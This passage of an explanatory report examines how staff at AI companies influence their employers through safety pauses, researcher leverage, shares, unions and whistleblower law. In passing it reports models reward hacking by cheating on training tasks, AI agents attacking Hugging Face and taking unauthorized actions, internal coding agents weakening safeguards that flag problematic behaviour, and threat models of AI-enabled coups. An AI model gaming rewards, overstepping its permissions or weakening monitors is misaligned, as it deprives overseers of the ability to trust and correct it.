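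The statement may have influenced how the companies described their actions. OpenAI called its pause "pacing", which was the word the signers had used. Each company could also announce a delay knowing that its main competitor had endorsed the principle. Coxon himself thought "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between the American companies more viable.

### Safety staff with the power to stop work

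Anthropic's April freeze came more than three months before the statement. The company's teams were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and models were learning to collect rewards by cheating. During the freeze, the teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the system, and Anthropic withdrew more than 10% of the environments until they were fixed. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, in an effort led by its security team.

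These employees used their ordinary jobs to change what the company did, as the privacy reviewers who obstructed Dragonfly at Google had also done. A safety researcher who can withhold approval from a training run has more control over it than a thousand people who sign a letter about training in general. That power lasts only as long as management grants it, and it can fail in routine ways. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use.

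### What continued during the pauses

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the pause. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that the model might be critically dangerous in the hands of a hacker. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Axios observed in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that "neither is stopping". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused the companies of paying lip service to a slowdown while training and deploying new models.

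OpenAI did accept delays to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. But the pauses were short, and the companies set their own terms. Steven Adler, whose organisation had helped with the employees' statement, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of each company deciding for itself.

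Both companies also had more to lose from a long delay than a year earlier. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares would also lose money if a pause lowered share prices.

### The delay of November 2026

Worry among staff had spread by late autumn. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the models they were using internally. Mills's sources can show that the fear was common among people willing to talk to a journalist, but not what share of staff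 felt it.

Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

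Staff influence is more plausible here than in the summer, because no security failure explains the timing and Anthropic's safety leaders had said openly that the company lacked a plan. The news report cannot have caused the delay, which had already begun. But no employee is known to have demanded the delay, and Amodei had been arguing for slower development since September. Without an internal record, it is impossible to tell whether he listened to Hubinger and Marks or had agreed with them all along.

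Amodei describes one way employees put pressure on AI companies, through hiring rather than protest. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is his own account, and it makes his company look good. The approach would also work only for people several companies want to hire, and it gives them no say over Anthropic after they join. Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", regardless of what his more worried employees think.

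## How much AI companies still depend on their researchers

The hiring pressure Amodei describes works only because AI companies compete for a small number of people. Most software engineers lost bargaining power when the job market weakened after 2022, but leading AI researchers gained it. They have mostly used it to get higher pay or backing for their own companies, and rarely to try to change what an employer sells or releases.

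### What makes a researcher hard to replace

Training a frontier model costs so much that a company can try only a few ideas at full size. Researchers test the rest in small experiments and judge which results will hold up in a much larger model. Few people outside the leading companies have been able to practise this, and the companies keep secret much of what their staff have learned. A researcher who joins a competitor takes some of that knowledge, and colleagues may follow.

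Pay shows how much companies want AI researchers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down about half that. A DeepMind engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said Google raised pay for its own AI researchers while Meta was making such offers. In 2026, Google also gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses.

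The bonuses did not keep everyone. In a single week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Shazeer had left Google once before, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Google got him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up. DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because competitors made generous offers, Google had fallen behind, and they wanted shares in companies about to go public. The moves are good evidence that leading researchers are scarce, but they tell us little about dissent.

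### Jeff Dean and three colleagues

On 5 August 2026, news broke that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him.

Sundar Pichai repeatedly tried to keep Dean, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its computing power, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both are signs of how much the four mattered to Google, which apparently preferred having a stake in their next project to cutting ties. Peter Liu, a former Google employee quoted by Axios, wrote that "More talent will be leaving".

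Alphabet's shares fell about 5% that day, but the drop is weak evidence of Dean's importance because Google had also just announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind, and investors were reacting to both. Google called the two moves unconnected. Dean's exit also can't explain the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had already missed several release dates.

Four researchers might have stopped the Pentagon deal by jointly threatening to leave in April, but there is no public evidence that they did. On the rough estimate given earlier, refusing the Pentagon's terms would have cost Google $240 million to $1.14 billion more than the bad publicity from accepting them. A threat by all four to leave would have made refusing the cheaper choice if Google expected each departure to cost it $60 million to $285 million. Meta's offer to Deitke falls within that range, but it overstates the net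 loss because a company that loses a researcher also stops paying them.

### Why researchers rarely use this power

An employer would usually rather raise a researcher's pay than change a policy. A bonus costs a known amount and settles the matter with one person, whereas dropping a customer sets a precedent. Money can also split a group. Alex Turner appealed to Dean to oppose the Pentagon deal. He relied on one person partly because Pichai could have used bonuses to win over members of a larger group.

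The researchers with the most leverage tend to lead the projects their colleagues object to. They have spent years on this work and often agree with the company's strategy. Managers also stop believing researchers who threaten to resign too often, so a chief scientist who dislikes ten decisions has to accept most of them.

### Shares and stock market listings

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages while they stay. Anyone who resigns gives up any unvested shares. Even vested shares can be hard to sell if the company is private, so employees have a reason to stay on good terms with it until it goes public.

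Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for a stock market listing on 19 November. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), the company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity. That is an average of about $44 million each, but early employees will have far more than recent recruits, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, had none.

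Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), employees and other holders can sell further batches from mid-December, and the remaining restrictions end in stages over about a year.

These restrictions on when people can sell shares are less of a reason to stay than they may seem, because they apply to former employees too. Someone who resigns keeps the vested shares and can sell them on the same timetable. But employees waiting to sell have a reason not to say anything that might lower the price, whether they stay or leave.

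A listing can also make dissent easier, because someone who has just sold $4 million of shares can afford to lose a job. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility of an exodus on the day trading began, and two weeks later it is too early to tell. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI's listing had slipped towards 2027, so its staff may have to wait longer. Google's employees can already sell their shares, so for them a competitor's coming listing is a reason to leave.

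Employees' shares may also give them some formal influence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would help staff who side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, but not staff who oppose them.

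### Non-compete terms

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California courts won't enforce one against an ordinary employee, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI and start at Anthropic soon afterwards. British courts will enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paying them while they waited.

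These terms weaken a threat to quit. They make leaving less attractive to researchers, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they protect the company from the worst consequence of a departure, a stronger competitor. Researchers can still leave the industry in protest, but managers have less to fear from that than from researchers leaving to build AI elsewhere.

### Staying or leaving

Many worried researchers stay because they believe someone less careful would replace them. AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. Samuel Marks of Anthropic replied to Coxon that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

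This argument is harder for employees to make if they also claim to be hard to replace, because their resignation would then slow the company down even if their successor cared less about safety. The successor's views matter a good deal when the company can quickly find someone equally skilled, since a resignation then hardly slows it down. The argument is therefore most convincing for jobs that many people have the technical skill to do but in which caution makes a difference, such as deciding whether a model has passed a safety test.

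People in such jobs can change decisions, as the April freeze at Anthropic and the ethics review of Google's drone-swarm bid showed. People who stay can also take up safety work when a crisis makes it a priority. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety, and the aftermath of its models' attack on Hugging Face.

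But a senior position doesn't guarantee influence. Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout Google's negotiations with the Pentagon, yet Google apparently got weaker limits than OpenAI. He may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't easily tell. Companies can also fire employees who stay, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

Resigning lets a researcher speak more freely and deprives the company of their work. But resignations have mostly informed the public, as Coxon's did, or changed the rules on speaking out, as Daniel Kokotajlo's helped to do at OpenAI, and neither of those two resignations stopped a model.

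Comparing people who stay with people who resign is unfair to those who stay, because their successes tend to be private, while resignations are public. Even so, the case for staying looks strong only for someone with the authority to stop or delay work. It is weaker for a researcher whose job is to make models more capable, because that work brings the systems they fear closer.

### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

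A threat to quit works only if leaving would hurt the company's research, and AI companies are trying to automate that research. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

The best recent measurements come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

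The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, and it does not measure whether agents can judge which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can handle, in which case part of the improvement came from the researchers.

The figures also don't show how many researchers OpenAI could do without. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time. In the other cases, someone would still have to notice the failures and correct them.

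Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern but use a different measure. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

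Forecasts of much faster automation may be wrong about researchers' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with an estimate, extrapolated from benchmarks, of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability. The estimated length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so researchers can't assume they will remain hard to replace for long.

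### Losing the people who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that automation could remove an old check on the abuse of power. Leaders who want to seize power illegitimately have always needed help from many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, work slowly or tell others what is happening. If AI systems can do the same work, and leaders can make those systems loyal to themselves, they no longer need those people.

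The danger could appear early at AI companies because they are automating their own research and would have the most capable systems first. A few executives might direct a large AI workforce while hardly anyone else knew what it was doing. Even without a coup, staff would find it harder to expose a secret project, as Google employees did with Dragonfly, if none of them had worked on it.

A project that needs more people is more likely to have one who refuses to work on it or exposes it. In a hypothetical case where each person has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is more than 99% with 50 people and 41% with five. A leader could lower the chance further by choosing the five for their loyalty.

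Davidson and co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and want outsiders to examine those systems for hidden loyalties. A model that reliably refused could replace part of the check that employees provided when they could refuse, and perhaps improve on it, since frightened employees often comply. But the company decides what its models refuse, and a customer can ask for fewer refusals. Agents may also damage the safeguards that people rely on. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

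### Fewer experts, each worth more

The opposing view is that automation makes the remaining experts more valuable. When agents can write code and run experiments, progress depends more on the people who decide what to try and recognise a bad result. Each of those people also directs more work. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher leaves, the company may get much less from that computing.

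The OpenAI researchers interviewed criticised AI agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. This suggests that researchers consider many colleagues easier to do without than the agents, but it doesn't show how easily the company could do without the respondents themselves.

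Both views could be right for a while. If ten hard-to-replace people, each costing Google $24 million to lose, could have changed its decision, then five would be enough if automation doubled what each was worth. Meanwhile, the resignations of hundreds of their colleagues might no longer matter. A mass threat to resign, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, would then lose most of its force, and the power to object would pass to a few senior people who are close to management and own many shares.

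## Unions and whistleblower law as formal channels

Employees without a famous researcher's bargaining power can get some protection from a union or a whistleblower law, but neither gives them much control over what their company releases or sells. A union that wins legal recognition in Britain can make an employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over whom it sells to. Whistleblower laws mainly protect the person who reports a danger and leave the company to decide what to do about it.

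### The DeepMind campaign in London

Google's British staff first sought union recognition over ordinary working conditions. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the 2023 layoffs, reorganisations and disciplinary procedures among the reasons for a joint campaign with the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The two unions took a case to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides recognition disputes. It published its decisions as *CAC Outcome* (2025). Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following May.

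The union campaign at Google DeepMind started over military work. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reports that WIRED traced it to February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its Pentagon deal, the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) notes that other staff had no vote. The unions have not published their membership, so it is unclear how many people the 98% represents.

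The organisers wanted Google to restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries. They also wanted individuals to be able to turn down projects on ethical grounds, which the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal". One researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

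On 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the talks to human resources, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November. WIRED reported that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the group at 1,200. The committee may still have to settle who belongs to the group. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon, but nobody had announced a date.

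### How recognition works

The committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, covers applications made since 30 October 2026. The process has five steps:

1. The union asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined group of workers, the bargaining unit. An employer that refuses but agrees to talk gets 20 working days to negotiate, which the two sides can extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).
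2. If they reach no agreement, the union applies to the committee. The employer has five working days to respond and list everyone in the unit. A panel of three then decides whether to accept the application, which requires at least 10% of the unit to be union members.
3. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides.
4. The panel can recognise the union without a ballot if more than half of the unit are members. If it orders a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
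5. The two sides agree on how to bargain, or the panel imposes a procedure that is normally legally enforceable.

The third step can cause long arguments. The CWU also represents British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, and their case went to the committee because the union and the foundation disagreed over whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The same question matters at DeepMind, where the unions could at least try to include the senior researchers who lead teams, because British law, unlike US law, does not automatically exclude supervisors.

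Winning a ballot has become easier. Until April 2026, a union needed the support of a majority of voters and at least 40% of everyone in the unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that the government has removed the 40% rule, and that unions no longer have to show likely majority support when applying. The DeepMind organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. If 600 of 1,200 people voted, the unions would now need 301 votes, compared with 480 (80% of those voting) under the old rule.

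Ministers can also lower the membership requirement from 10% to as little as 2%, but must consult first, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Acas lists a freeze on the bargaining unit among the reforms, which makes it harder for an employer to dilute the union's support by hiring more people after the union applies.

### Access to the workplace

Since 30 October, unions have also had a general right to enter workplaces, the first in Great Britain according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). They can use it to recruit and represent people who are not yet members, but not to organise industrial action (Irwin Mitchell, *Trade union access*, 2026). Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000.

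Google signed an access agreement within days, though with a different union, Prospect. The union can now talk to Google's more than 7,000 British employees in person and online, and hold sessions at the King's Cross headquarters (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect had reached a similar deal with Meta in September. Google told Kelly (2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*) that it had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation". The agreement is therefore good evidence that the law works, though only weak evidence that Google has become friendlier to unions.

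A union with a right to contact staff could partly make up for Google's closed internal forums, because it would not depend on a mailing list that managers control. But it would still have to find out about a secret contract before it could tell anyone.

### The Rockstar vote

Easier rules don't guarantee that a union will win recognition. In November 2026, British employees of Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, voted against recognising a union. Kerr (2026) reported in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* that 1,544 people voted, 93.2% of those eligible. The ballot overlapped with the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI, which may have helped the company. Rockstar presented the result as support for its "direct relationships" with staff.

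If turnout matched Rockstar's, the DeepMind unions would need about 560 votes instead of 301, so they would have to persuade hundreds of people who may never have signed a petition. DeepMind's staff have a stronger grievance over military work, but some who dislike the contracts may still see no need for a union, especially if they are well paid.

A union that lost would also have to wait to try again, because the committee cannot accept another application from the same union for much the same unit within three years of accepting the first. By then, automation may have made many of the voters easier to replace. Steinhorn's interviewees gave this risk as a reason to organise now.

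### What Google would have to negotiate

The organisers' main demands fall largely outside what the law would require Google to discuss. Under compulsory recognition, collective bargaining means negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to cover more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is already citing this limit to argue that it need not negotiate over contracts or technologies.

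The courts have read the phrase fairly generously. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the airline argued that it had to negotiate only over proposals that would give individual pilots contractual rights. The union wanted to bargain over a detailed system for drawing up rosters, and the Court of Appeal held that most of it qualified. But rosters determine when people work, and a demand to drop the Pentagon as a customer has no comparable link to hours or pay.

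A right to refuse work is a less clear case. Elsewhere in the same Act, collective bargaining includes the "allocation of work or the duties of employment", which would plausibly cover such a right, but Parliament expressly excluded that wider definition from compulsory recognition. The unions might do better to ask that nobody lose pay or a bonus for refusing a project, since that demand relates to pay, although no court is known to have ruled on a similar one.

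Google could also agree to negotiate over more issues, and a union can strike to press it to do so. British law uses the wider list to determine which strikes are lawful, so staff could probably strike for a right to refuse military work even though Google has no duty to bargain over it. A strike to make Google cancel a government contract would be much riskier, because a court might treat it as political. In May, the CWU described plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on products such as Gemini. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before resigning, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but added that DeepMind was not close to one.

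Even with the right to refuse, employees could not end a contract if enough of their colleagues were willing to do the work. But refusing would be less risky, so more people might do it. Employees could then cause the company some of the loss that a departure would, without anyone leaving.

### What the whistleblower laws protect

A whistleblower acts alone, usually in secret, and doesn't need the support of a majority of colleagues. The table compares the main laws that staff at frontier AI companies could use, along with a bill in the US Congress.

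| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom | Remedy | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, legal costs | In force since January 2026 |
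| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including former workers and contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Bill introduced in May 2025, not known to have passed |
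| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers | Lawbreaking, or likely danger to health or safety | Employer or listed regulators; others on stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit | In force since 1999 |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its whistleblower protection covers only staff who assess safety risks, which excludes most employees at those companies. An engineer in pretraining can still rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. But the engineer does not have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

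The European rules help few people who build frontier models, since most of them work in the United States or Britain. An employee in San Francisco could report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, but would struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer. The federal bill would close most of these gaps for US staff. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

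### Lawful but reckless decisions

The Right to Warn signers complained that whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Few laws forbid an AI company to release a model too soon, so an employee who reports a reckless release may not be protected. SB 53 partly fixes this by protecting safety employees who report a grave danger, even if the company has broken no rule.

The danger has to be very large to qualify, though. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The complaints of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers would probably not have qualified, since they were about haste rather than a danger on that scale. Zoë Hitzig's fear that adverts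 in ChatGPT would lead to manipulation probably would not have qualified either.

British law sets no minimum amount of harm, but the harm must be "likely". In 2003 an employment appeal tribunal held that this means more probable than not, though the case concerned a different kind of report under the same Act. A DeepMind researcher who put the chance of disaster at 10% might therefore have no protection for reporting it, even though most people would want to know.

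Military uses are even harder to report. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. An employee who objected to the term in Google's Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use would have little to report under either law.

SB 53 also lets employees report some broken promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test its own framework requires has broken the law. Staff can then cite a specific violation, but companies also have a reason to write vague frameworks.

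None of these laws gives employees a general right to take their concerns to the public. SB 53 does not protect a post on X or a call to a journalist. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Yet publicity has produced most of the changes staff have won, including OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements.

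### What the companies promise

Companies' own policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised in October 2024 to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy, and to let complaints about the official in charge go to the board. SB 53 has since made part of this compulsory by requiring large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel, send anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors every quarter.

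Liguori published a DeepMind employment agreement that barred researchers for life from expressing negative opinions about the company, and said she had found nothing as restrictive at any other frontier laboratory. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clauses retroactively and credits Liguori's campaign, plausibly, though DeepMind researchers had also asked for changes. British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the clause mattered most for criticism of lawful decisions, the kind most of DeepMind's dissenters wanted to express.

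There is little public evidence that anyone has used these channels successfully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said that he had sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate, and that human resources had then warned him about the memo. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts illegally discouraged reports to regulators. By then, OpenAI had already started to change its exit terms after press coverage.

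A whistleblower report that worked might never become public, so the lack of known successes is only weak evidence that reporting fails. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports made under SB 53, which should give the first indication of how often safety staff use the law.

### A disputed model release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks, and a safety tester believes the tests of whether it would help users with biological weapons are incomplete.

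A recognised union could do little in that time. It could object to the hours testers were working to meet the deadline, and the employer would have to negotiate over those hours but could still launch anyway. A lawful strike needs a ballot and ten days' notice. If the union had already negotiated a right to refuse work, a tester could decline to finish a rushed evaluation, but that would delay the release only if nobody else could finish it.

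In California, the tester could report the danger to the attorney general and challenge any retaliation in court. But under SB 53 the attorney general can only seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and cannot approve or delay a model. That sum is trivial for OpenAI or Google, although an investigation around the time of a stock market listing would be more embarrassing.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, though only in the EU market. A tester's evidence could help it decide what to investigate. An investigation would almost certainly take longer than two weeks, so the Commission would probably act after the release.

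An internal report is the quickest of these routes because it can reach someone with the authority to postpone the launch that day, but it also depends most on that person's willingness to listen. A tester who suspects managers will ignore the warning could report to the attorney general at the same time, since SB 53 does not require employees to complain internally first.
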